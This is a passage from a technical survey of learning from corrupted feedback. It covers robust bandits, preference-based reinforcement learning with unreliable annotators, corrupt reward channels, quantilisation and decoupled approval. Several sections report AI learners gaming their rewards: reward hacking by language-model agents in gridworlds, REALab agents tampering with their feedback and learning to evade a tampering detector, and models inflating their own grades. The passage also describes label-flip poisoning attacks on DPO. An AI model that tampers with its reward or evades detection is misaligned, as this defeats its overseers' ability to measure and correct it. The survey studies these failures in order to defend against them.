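Corrupting one report by $c$ adds at most $|c|\,w\,u(x)$ to the error in $\hat\theta$, measured on the learner's uncertainty scale. The weight keeps $w\,u(x)$ at or below $\alpha$, so all the corruption together adds at most $\alpha C$. If $d = 4$, $C = 50$, and the noise and the length of $\theta$ are both on a scale of 1, the recommended threshold is $\alpha = (\sqrt d + 1)/C = 0.06$.

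| Uncertainty $u(x)$ | Weight $w$ | Most that an error of 1 can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The full budget adds at most 50 × 0.06 = 3, about as much as ordinary noise. Without weights, it could add up to 50 if every false report concerned an action with an uncertainty of 1.

In exchange, the learner gets less from honest reports on unfamiliar actions. With these settings, it would need about 520 reports on the same new action before a further report got full weight. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more protection and slower learning, and He and colleagues choose it to balance the two. Their regret is at most of order

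$$d\sqrt T + dC$$

up to logarithms. This matches the known lower bounds of $d\sqrt T$ without corruption and $dC$ with it. In the example the terms are 400 and 200. An earlier guarantee of order $d\sqrt T + dC\sqrt T$ would give 20,400, which is more than the number of rounds.

### The cost of not knowing the budget

When $C$ is unknown, He et al. replace it with a guess $\bar C$ in the formula for $\alpha$. If the guess is at least as large as the true budget, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T + d\bar C$. If it is too small, the regret may be linear in $T$. Setting $\bar C = \sqrt T$ keeps the regret at order $d\sqrt T$ for any budget up to $\sqrt T$. In the example, $\sqrt T = 100$, so this guarantee covers the budget of 50.

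They also prove that this is about the best possible against an adversary that sees the action. A corruption budget of order $R/d$ can force linear regret on any algorithm whose regret without corruption is at most $R$. Raising $\bar C$ to 1,000 would protect against a budget ten times larger, but the regret guarantee for honest reports would rise from order 400 to order 4,000.

Bogunovic and colleagues use a margin that starts wide and shrinks over the epochs, which adds a term of order $C^2$ when $C$ is unknown. Their proof requires $C$ to be at most a small fraction of $\sqrt T$, which is below 1 when $T = 10{,}000$, so their main bound for unknown $C$ doesn't apply to a budget of 50.

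If the adversary must choose its corruption before the learner's action is drawn, the learner can avoid most of this extra regret. Combining COBE, a 2022 model-selection method, with He and colleagues' algorithm gives regret of order $d\sqrt T + dC$ without knowing $C$. The table shows the regret that corruption adds to the best of these guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithms, for $K = 2$, $d = 4$ and $C = 50$.

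| Problem | Does the learner know $C$? | Adversary commits first | Adversary sees the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ separate arms | Yes | $C$ = 50 | $KC$ = 100 |
| $K$ separate arms | No | $C$ = 50 | $KC^2$ = 5,000 |
| Linear, $d$ features | Yes | $dC$ = 200 | $dC$ = 200 |
| Linear, $d$ features | No | $dC$ = 200 | $d\sqrt T$ = 400, if $C \le \sqrt T$ |

Varied contexts can also make up for not knowing $C$. Bogunovic and colleagues study a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the highest estimated reward. If the contexts vary enough at random, the learner gathers information about every component of $\theta$ without deliberately exploring. Its regret is then of order $(\sqrt{dT} + C)/\lambda_0$ up to logarithmic factors, where $\lambda_0$ measures how varied the contexts are.

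Bogunovic and colleagues tested the greedy learner with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and $C = 50$, using an attack that reversed the sign of the true rewards. Regret had nearly levelled off by the end when the contexts had enough random variation, but was still rising steadily when they had none. The learner also recovered from attacks in a test on film ratings with 20,000 rounds and $C = 150$, although they caution that stronger attacks may exist.

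Average regret can hide the harm that corruption does in the worst runs. In another test, they compared their elimination method, without giving it $C$, with two standard algorithms over 40,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 150. All three had similar average regret by the end, but in the worst two of ten runs, the standard algorithms' regret kept growing linearly while the elimination method's levelled off.

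*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) covers rewards that depend on $\theta \cdot x$ through a nonlinear function, such as the probability of a click. Its guarantee requires only an upper bound on $C$, though a loose bound raises the regret. It also finds that when the adversary sees the action, no algorithm can in general match the known-budget result for every unknown $C$.

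*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) considers a seller who sets a price in each round. It shows that even if the adversary plans everything in advance, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order $C + \log T$ with probability $1 - 1/T$ without knowing $C$. This is consistent with Hu and Chen's bound, which has an extra factor of $\log T$ and covers only expected regret.

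*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that corruption can increase regret even when the learner doesn't have to sacrifice reward to explore. In its example, two actions have opposite average rewards, so feedback on either is equally informative about both. Worst-case regret is still at least $\frac{1}{16}\min(\sqrt T, \sqrt{C/\Delta})$, provided that $C \ge 1/\Delta$ and $T \ge 1/\Delta^2$. For $T = 10{,}000$, $C = 50$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, this bound is only about 3, but it grows as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks or the budget $C$ rises.

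Additive guarantees are harder to get when rewards are not linear. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) allows any finite class $F$ of possible reward functions and lets the adversary corrupt up to $C$ rounds that it picks in advance. With $C$ known, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T D\,(C + \log|F|)}$$

up to logarithms, where $D$ measures how hard the class is to explore. If $D = 4$ and $\log|F| = 10$, a budget of 50 raises this from about 630 to about 1,550 over 10,000 rounds. An additive cost of $DC$ would have raised it to only about 830.

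### Weights on rounds, not on sources

In He and colleagues' algorithm, the learner computes each weight from the action it picked and the actions it picked before. The weight doesn't depend on the reported reward or on who reported it, so it doesn't measure anyone's reliability. An honest expert and a saboteur who report on the same unfamiliar action get the same low weight, and both get full weight once the learner knows that kind of action well.

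A total budget is useful when reports are anonymous or when an attacker can open new accounts at will, because a source has no reputation to build up and then exploit. But it wastes information if the learner knows who sent each report, because a source that has been wrong 100 times still counts as much as one that has always been right. Shi and colleagues' model instead gives each source its own budget.

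A persistent bias eventually exceeds any fixed budget, and also the guess of $\sqrt T$ for an unknown $C$. A bias of 0.005 per round adds up to 50 over 10,000 rounds, which is less than $\sqrt T = 100$. Over 100,000 rounds it adds up to 500, which is more than $\sqrt T \approx 316$, so the guess would no longer be safe.

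## Several preference sources, each with a budget

When the learner knows who sent each report, each source can have its own corruption budget. Shi and colleagues study this case for sources that compare behaviour instead of scoring it. The learner runs for $K$ episodes ($K$ no longer counts arms). An episode might be one attempt at a task by a robot or one answer from a language model. In episode $k$, the learner runs its current policy to produce a trajectory $\tau_k$, and a fixed reference policy, such as a controller that engineers have already approved, to produce $\tau_{k,0}$. Each of $M$ sources then picks the trajectory it prefers.

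A source that judged only by the true reward would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability $p^*_k = \sigma(R^*(\tau_k) - R^*(\tau_{k,0}))$, where $\sigma$ is a known function such as the logistic. Source $m$ actually does so with probability $p^m_k$, and every source must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p^m_k - p^*_k| \le \omega$$

The errors can depend on everything that has happened so far. The example in this section has $K = 10{,}000$, $M = 25$ and $\omega = 20$, which allows each source an average error of 0.002 per episode.

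Shi and colleagues measure each episode's regret as the gap between the best policy's chance of being preferred to the reference and the current policy's chance. A total regret of 40 over 10,000 episodes means that the learner's chance was on average 0.4 percentage points below the best policy's.

### What more sources can and cannot fix

Suppose first that the learner knows how its actions change the state and only has to learn the preferences. Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is then at most of order

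$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the number of features. In the example this is 20 + 20 = 40.

The first term comes from noise. The 25 sources give 250,000 labels over the run, enough to detect a difference in preference probability of about $1/\sqrt{250{,}000} = 0.002$. A learner that can't tell apart two policies this close may lose 0.002 in every episode, or 20 in total.

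The second term comes from bias, and more sources don't reduce it. Suppose one action should beat the reference 50.2% of the time and another 50%, but all 25 sources report a win 50% of the time for both actions. Each source is wrong by at most 0.002 per episode, which is within the budget. The labels contain no information about which action is better, so the learner picks the worse action half the time on average and loses 5,000 × 0.002 = 10.

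Shi and colleagues use these two arguments to prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\max(\sqrt{K/M}, \omega)$. The sum of two terms is at most twice the larger one, so the upper and lower bounds depend on $K$, $M$ and $\omega$ in the same way.

| Sources | $\sqrt{K/M}$ | $\omega$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
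| 2,500 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Noise and bias matter equally at $K/\omega^2 = 25$ sources. After that, even a hundredfold increase in sources doesn't halve the total.

### The four steps of the algorithm

In each episode the algorithm first fits a reward model to the past comparisons. Let $q_R(\tau,\tau_0) = \sigma(R(\tau) - R(\tau_0))$ be the chance that reward model $R$ gives to a preference for $\tau$, and let $f^m_t$ be 1 if source $m$ preferred the learner's trajectory in episode $t$ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm minimises

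$$\sum_{t<k} w_t \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(q_R(\tau_t,\tau_{t,0}) - f^m_t\big)^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(1,\Upsilon_t)}}$$

Here $\Upsilon_t$ measures how much the plausible reward models differed on comparison $t$, relative to how much they differed on earlier ones. If $\Upsilon_t = 16$, the comparison gets a weight of 0.25. This weighting adapts the uncertainty weights of He and colleagues to preferences. The algorithm also tracks every reward model that fits almost as well as the best one.

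The second step estimates transitions, meaning how actions change the state. The algorithm learns only the average value of the next state, not the probability of every next state. If an open door is worth 1 and a closed one 0, that average is the chance that the action opens the door.

False labels change which transitions the learner observes, even though they don't corrupt the observations themselves. Suppose a robot can push a door or turn its handle, and early false labels make turning look bad. The robot then rarely turns the handle and learns little about what turning does, so it can't predict accurately how well turning would work, even if the sources are honest from then on. The algorithm therefore weights transition data by uncertainty too, which keeps this indirect damage proportional to $\omega$.

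In the third step, the algorithm chooses a policy optimistically. It estimates each policy's chance of beating the reference, adds a bonus for uncertainty about preferences and transitions, and runs the policy with the highest total. The robot may try the handle again because it knows little about the handle.

The last step thins out the history, because a few old observations could otherwise have too much influence on the bonuses. The algorithm keeps each observation with a probability $p$, which is higher if the observation helps distinguish between plausible models, and counts each kept observation $1/p$ times. With $p = 0.1$, an observation has a one-in-ten chance of being kept and then counts as ten, so its average count is still one. Thinning adds some error to the bound, but the learner can reduce this error by keeping more data.

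### What pooling without weights can cost

The obvious alternative is to pool all the labels with equal weight and allow only for noise. Shi and colleagues state that there are cases in which an optimistic learner of this kind has regret of order

$$\min(\omega\sqrt K,\ K)$$

In the example this is 20 × 100 = 2,000, compared with 40 for the weighted algorithm.

The two-arm example from the previous section shows how a loss this large can happen. Suppose action A should beat the reference 60% of the time and action B 40%. With one report per round, the elimination algorithm dropped A after 28 false reports on each arm. With 25 labels per episode, the learner's margin is five times narrower. If every source reports for four episodes that A loses to the reference and B beats it, the learner drops A after trying each action twice. By then each source has used 2.4 of its budget of 20. The learner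 then loses 0.2 per episode, or about 2,000 in total.

An optimistic learner would try A again occasionally, but each source has enough budget left to give false answers on about 29 of those tries. The extra sources make the learner confident sooner, so it is easier to mislead when they all err together.

The general formula is less well supported than this example. Shi and colleagues show that the problem contains a corrupted linear bandit and cite earlier work, including the paper by He and colleagues, for the size of the loss. They don't construct a case that produces $\omega\sqrt K$. But the $C\sqrt K$ term that He and colleagues derive for unweighted regression is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a learner can lose that much.

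### When transitions are unknown

If the learner also has to learn the transitions, the bound for linear models becomes

$$d_T\sqrt{K/M} + \omega\,(d_T + H d_P) + \sqrt{H^2 d_P^3 K}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $d_T$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of features that describe trajectories and transitions. With five steps and two features of each kind, the terms in the example are 40, 240 and 1,414. If the transitions were known, the total would be only 80.

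The last term doesn't fall as $M$ rises, because all the sources judge the same two trajectories and the learner sees each transition only once, however many sources it consults. Increasing the number of sources from 25 to 100 reduces the total only from 1,694 to 1,674. Shi and colleagues list a tighter transition term as future work.

### One bad source among 25

The guarantee requires every source to stay within the same $\omega$. Suppose one of the 25 is inverted, like the expert in TriTrust-PBRL's tests who always marked the worse clip. If the ideal probability is 73% in each episode, the inverted source's is 27%, so it is wrong by 0.46 each time and exceeds its budget in the 44th episode. Its errors add up to 4,600 over the run. Setting $\omega = 4{,}600$ would cover this source but raise the bound to 4,620.

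The proof actually needs less than the stated assumption. All the labels in an episode get the same weight, so the fit depends only on their average:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} (q - f^m)^2 = M(q - \bar f)^2 + \text{a constant}$$

Only errors in the average probability therefore matter. If the other 24 sources are perfect, these errors add up to 4,600/25 = 184, and the same argument gives a bound of about 204. This bound is much better than 4,620, but it still grows in proportion to $K$. A learner that ignored the inverted source would have a bound of about 20.

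The algorithm can't find the inverted source, because averaging discards who gave which answer. If 15 of the 25 sources prefer the learner's trajectory, the fit uses 0.6 whichever 15 they are, so every source effectively has the same global trust weight. The data would support separate weights, since all 25 sources judge the same pairs. Dawid and Skene's method needs this overlap to estimate error rates, and TriTrust-PBRL could give the inverted source negative trust.

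Persistent bias uses up any fixed budget, including this one. Shi and colleagues give the example of annotators who disagree about how long an answer should be. An annotator whose taste for long answers shifts their preference by five percentage points would use up a budget of 20 after 400 such comparisons, and the total shift has to stay within the budget even if the learner writes a long answer every time.

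As before, when $\omega$ is unknown, the learner needs a guessed upper limit on it, and the regret bound no longer applies if the guess is too low. When transitions are known, Shi and colleagues suggest a default of $\sqrt{K/M}$, which is 20 in the example. This default falls as sources are added, reaching 10 with 100 sources.

The paper reports no experiments. The theory also leaves out constants and assumes the learner can solve each step's optimisation problem exactly, so it is unclear how the algorithm would perform in practice.

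### Flipped labels and rare bad outcomes

Other recent work on corrupted preferences assumes a single stream of labels and limits how many an adversary can flip. That limit is roughly comparable to $\omega$, because shifting a probability by 0.002 changes one label in 500 on average. A budget of $\omega = 20$ therefore corresponds to about 20 changed labels from each source.

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that picks two actions in each round and sees one label. A strong adversary, which sees the actions and the true label first, can flip up to $C$ labels. Their algorithm also uses uncertainty weights, and its regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

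$$\frac{d\sqrt T + dC}{\kappa}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. They prove a matching lower bound for general functions of this kind. The slope appears because they measure regret in reward, and a small error in probability can correspond to a reward error up to $1/\kappa$ times as large.

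For the logistic function, $1/\kappa$ is about 10 if rewards can differ by 2, and about 400 if they can differ by 6. A second algorithm removes $\kappa$ from the part of the bound that grows with $T$, but not from the part that depends on $C$. An adversary can save its flips for comparisons in which one action is clearly better, where the function's slope is smallest. In simulations by Di and colleagues, their first algorithm beat existing methods under several kinds of attack.

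Corruption does more damage when the learner cares mainly about its worst outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its average reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of trajectories. As in Shi and colleagues' model, each episode produces a comparison with a reference, but there is only one source. If the transitions are known, the regret is at most of order

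$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the noise term is about 4.5 times larger than for ordinary average reward, and the corruption term is 20 times larger. Each of the worst trajectories counts up to $1/\alpha$ times as much as it would in an ordinary average, so errors concentrated on them do the most harm.

Ni and Lai also compared their method with a version that had no uncertainty weights. The weighted method had lower regret under all four attacks they tried. This supports the weighting that Shi and colleagues rely on, though only for a single source.

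### When the learner cannot collect more data

A developer who trains on a finished dataset can't seek out new comparisons to reduce uncertainty, as an online learner can. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change the trajectories as well as the labels in a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons.

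Their method fits a reward model, sets aside the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest probability, refits it to the rest and repeats. When trajectories may be corrupt, it first filters out unusual ones. It then chooses a policy pessimistically, preferring one that does well even under the least favourable plausible reward model, because no new data will be collected to correct an overestimate.

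The remaining loss depends on how much of the relevant behaviour the dataset covers. The table leaves out factors for episode length and number of features.

| Coverage of the data | Order of the loss | $\varepsilon$ = 1% | $\varepsilon$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\varepsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
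| Low relative condition number | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The last two conditions are weaker than uniform coverage. Under any of the three, adding data does not change the limit if the corrupted share stays the same. The online bounds behave similarly. If an adversary flips a fixed share of labels, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and regret becomes linear in $T$. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) obtains bounds of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when several agents learn from the same corrupted preferences.

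Many developers skip the reward model and train a language model on preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer a model towards a chosen policy by flipping a small, carefully selected set of labels, and proposes versions of DPO that defend against a limited number of flips.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models how the chance of a flipped label depends on the example and uses this model to correct the training loss. It sets no limit on the number of flips. If the flip model is right, the corrected loss on corrupted data has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean data, even if the total number of flips grows with the dataset. But the paper's guarantee for learning the flip model assumes that training starts from an accurate reward model or policy, which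 is hard to obtain from corrupted labels alone.

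## A reward channel that is corrupt in some states

A persistent error uses up any fixed corruption budget, so Everitt and colleagues instead limit the number of states in which the reward is wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has finitely many states and actions, true rewards $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the corruption functions $C_s$ introduced earlier, which never change. The learner always knows its current state but sees only the observed reward $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$.

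The model also covers badly designed rewards. In a boat-racing game, a learner earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found similar gaps between observed and true reward when language models played text versions of small gridworlds, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In a tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.3 but a true reward of 3.4. The prompts didn't state the goal, which may explain part of the gap. In a boat-race task, telling one model to complete laps raised its true reward from −9 to 22, out of a maximum of about 45.

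### Why some assumption about the corruption is necessary

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings could be correct, or both could be corrupt, with true rewards of 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot sees the same readings in either case, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share $p$ of its time in the shower, it loses $1-p$ per step in the first case and $p$ in the second, and one of these is at least 0.5. The worst possible robot loses 1 per step, so no robot can guarantee less than half the worst robot's loss.

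The no-free-lunch theorem extends this argument to any set of states. For every true reward function and corruption function, there is a mirror-image problem with

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(r) = C_s(1-r)$$

The two changes cancel, so the observed rewards are identical. In each step, the learner's true rewards in the two problems add up to 1, so over $t$ steps its totals add up to $t$. Let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the first problem. The highest total in the mirror image is then $t - G_{\min}$, and the learner's two regrets add up to

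$$G_{\max} + (t - G_{\min}) - t = G_{\max} - G_{\min}$$

This is the regret of the worst policy in the first problem, so the learner's regret must be at least half that amount in one of the two problems. The theorem applies when every reward function and every corruption function is possible.

Limiting the number of corrupt states to $q$ rules out most mirror images, but this limit alone doesn't ensure that an ordinary learner does well. Everitt and colleagues show this even under three conditions that favor the learner: it can get from any state to any other, it can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. The third condition means that, for every $\delta$, at most a share $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. For example, at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth have 0.9 or more.

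A learner that maximises observed reward can still settle in a corrupt state. A Bayesian learner, which treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones, can do equally badly. After visiting every state, it settles in the one it estimates to be best. But its observations could be the same if that state had the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst had a true reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states, and no further observation would change the learner's choice. With 100 states, either learner can lose 0.99 in true reward per step.

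### Choosing at random among states that look good

If an adversary can predict which state a learner will prefer, it can exploit the learner by corrupting that state. The first remedy is to choose at random, an approach called quantilisation that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The learner explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there.

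Suppose there are 100 states and at most one is corrupt. With $\delta = 0.9$, the list contains at least ten states. In the worst case one of the ten is corrupt and worth nothing, and the other nine are worth 0.9 each. The expected true reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per step. No state is worth more than 1, so the expected regret is at most 0.19 per step.

The threshold has to be high enough to exclude mediocre states, but low enough to keep the list long, so that the corrupt state is only a small part of it.

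| Threshold $\delta$ | States on the list, at least | Largest chance of picking the corrupt state | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 2% | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

With $|S|$ states, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, and the long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

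The regret is still linear, up to 1,900 over 10,000 steps in the example. The bound is also an average over the random choice. The learner never leaves the state it picks, so it may have a one-in-ten chance of spending the whole run in the corrupt state.

Adding random actions to an ordinary learner doesn't protect it the way quantilising does. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward of 0.99, and nine lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An ordinary learner prefers the corrupt state, and a random action leads there nine times out of ten. A quantilising learner picks one of the two states at random, with an even chance of picking the uncorrupted one.

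In most real tasks a learner can't earn reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses at random among policies whose rewards come from different states, so that it isn't just choosing between routes to the same corrupt state. They consider it unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every fixed policy. Its guarantee is also weaker when the learner spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states.

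### Tests on a small grid

Everitt and colleagues compared the simple version with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, and with a softmax version of Q-learning that chooses actions more randomly. They used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row is our calculation for a learner that picks evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

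| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.720 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilising learner did much better with two or four goal tiles, but its results varied widely because some runs ended on the corrupt tile.

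With one goal tile, all three thresholds select the same two tiles, so each should average about 0.45. The averages of 0.133 and 0.049 are too low to be due to chance over 100 runs, and the paper doesn't explain them. None of the grids meets the condition that high rewards are common, so these runs illustrate the method but don't test its bound.

### Letting states report on one another

The second remedy is to give the learner more information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where the sensor is broken. If it could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful, it could catch the error. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In state $s$, the learner receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ on the reward of a randomly chosen state $s'$, though some states may never provide reports on certain others.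 A state is corrupt if any report received there is false, and at most $q$ states are corrupt.

The learner can recover every true reward if each state $s'$ meets at least one of two conditions:

- the learner can observe its reward from a state that is known to be safe, such as the laboratory where the designers check the robot;
- the learner can observe its reward from more than $2q$ states.

Under the second condition, a majority vote identifies the true reward. Among $2q+1$ reports, at most $q$ are false, so at least $q+1$ give the true value. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. Once the learner has identified the true rewards, its regret is sublinear, whereas a quantilising learner may keep losing reward forever.

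The proof uses a random walk to collect the reports. Its bound on the expected time is finite, but with 100 states, four actions and at most ten steps on average between any two states, it is about $4 \times 10^{19}$ steps. A learner that planned its route would need far fewer steps.

Some kinds of feedback meet the conditions more easily than others. Careful human evaluation in the laboratory can cover any state, and so can stories about how people behave. A learner that infers rewards by watching a person act gets evidence mainly about nearby states, so it may have too few reports on a distant state. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such a learner has the maximum regret.

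### Numerous corrupt states and shared bias

Both methods get weaker as the number of corrupt states rises. The table shows each method's guarantee with 100 states, none of them known to be safe.

| Corrupt states | Quantilising: regret per step, at most | Cross-checking: reports needed on each state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 51 |
| 49 | 0.91 | 99 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 101, more than there are states |

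A shared bias defeats cross-checking even if it concerns only one state. Suppose the robot's supervisor wrongly believes that robots benefit from showers, and tells the robot so in every room. The reports all agree, so the majority vote returns the wrong answer. The supervisor gives one false report in each room, so every room counts as corrupt and $q = 100$.

The learner can't tell from the data whether corruption is limited to some states, because consistent corruption everywhere looks the same as no corruption. The same difficulty underlies the impossibility result for many evaluators in the next section. Everitt and colleagues consider a limit on corrupt states natural for sensor faults, which depend on where the learner is, but not for a supervisor's mistaken judgements.

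### Later work on cross-checking and decoupled feedback

Even when no other state provides information about a state's reward, comparing that reward with those of neighbouring states may reveal corruption. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than a known distance between them. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a corner tile shows a reward of 11 while the tiles one step away show 7 and 6, so the algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and replaces its reward with a cautious estimate. An ordinary learner pursued the false rewards and earned a true total of 48. The corrected learner earned 64, the maximum, but needed about twice as many episodes as a learner that saw the true rewards. If all the rewards in a region were inflated by the same amount, this check would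 detect the corruption only at the region's edges.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to actions. In each step, the learner draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and asks a supervisor about the other. It learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering with the feedback, and tampering adds 10 to the approval the learner receives in that step. The table shows the average approval for a learner that splits its time equally between working and tampering.

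| Feedback | Working | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| On the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| On an independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |
| On an independently drawn action, if tampering raises only the approval of tampering | 1 | 5 |

In the second row, tampering raises both averages by 5, so working stays ahead by its true margin of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy update is then the same as it would be without tampering. In the third row, their assumption fails because tampering affects the answers to some questions more than others.

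*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) tests learning from a corruptible reward channel in a simulated 3D world. The learner collects apples, and the distance between two movable blocks encodes its feedback, so it can falsify the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
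| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. The learner maximises approval one step at a time, so it has no reason to set up later tampering. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the tests don't show how well the method works with a fallible supervisor. A penalty for detected tampering did not help, because the learner learned to evade the detector.

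*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also uses one-step learning, with approval that doesn't depend on the action's actual outcome. This removes the incentive to block a camera now to cheat later, but a single action, such as flattery, can still win undeserved approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) adds noisy, misspecified and learned approval to the camera task.

Self-grading by language models is an extreme case of feedback that isn't decoupled. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models that graded their own answers. On summarisation, the average grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was also the reward, and by about 0.55 when the reward came from an external measure. Decoupling removed the incentive to inflate grades but not the models' existing overconfidence.

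Other recent methods compare several assessments of the same answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, score each answer in two ways and reduce its effect on training when the scores disagree. On medical questions, this raised an independent judge's average score from 0.271 to 0.317. They also prove that if an attack shifts both scores equally, any test based on the difference between the scores does no better than guessing.

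A model's own answers are especially likely to share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable verifiers, describes a run that rewarded answers for matching the majority of the model's attempts. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising. In another study it reviews, adding a check by Lean, which verifies formal proofs, worked as well for three models as training on known correct answers.

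## When most sources are corrupt: auditing against known truths

A majority vote fails when most of the reports are false in the same way. No other way of combining the reports can solve this problem in general, because the same reports may fit two opposite accounts of which sources are honest. An audit, an occasional check against something known to be true, can distinguish between them.

### Two worlds with identical reports

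Suppose ten sources score two answers, A and B. One answer has a true reward of 0.6 and the other has 0.4, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With enough reports, the average scores settle at these values:

| Sources | Score for A | Score for B | World 1, where A is better | World 2, where B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Honest | Reversed |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Reversed | Honest |
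| 5 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninformative | Uninformative |

As with the robot in the shower, the learner sees the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its losses in the two worlds add up to 0.2 per round, so in one of them it loses at least 0.1 per round, or at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Collecting more reports or using a better aggregate doesn't help, because the reports are the same in both worlds.

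The argument applies whenever at most half of the sources are honest. An equally large group can then report the opposite, while any remaining sources provide no useful information. If the two answers differ by $\Delta$ and the disputed situations make up a share $\mu$ of rounds, the regret over $T$ rounds is at least $\mu\Delta T/2$ in one of the worlds.

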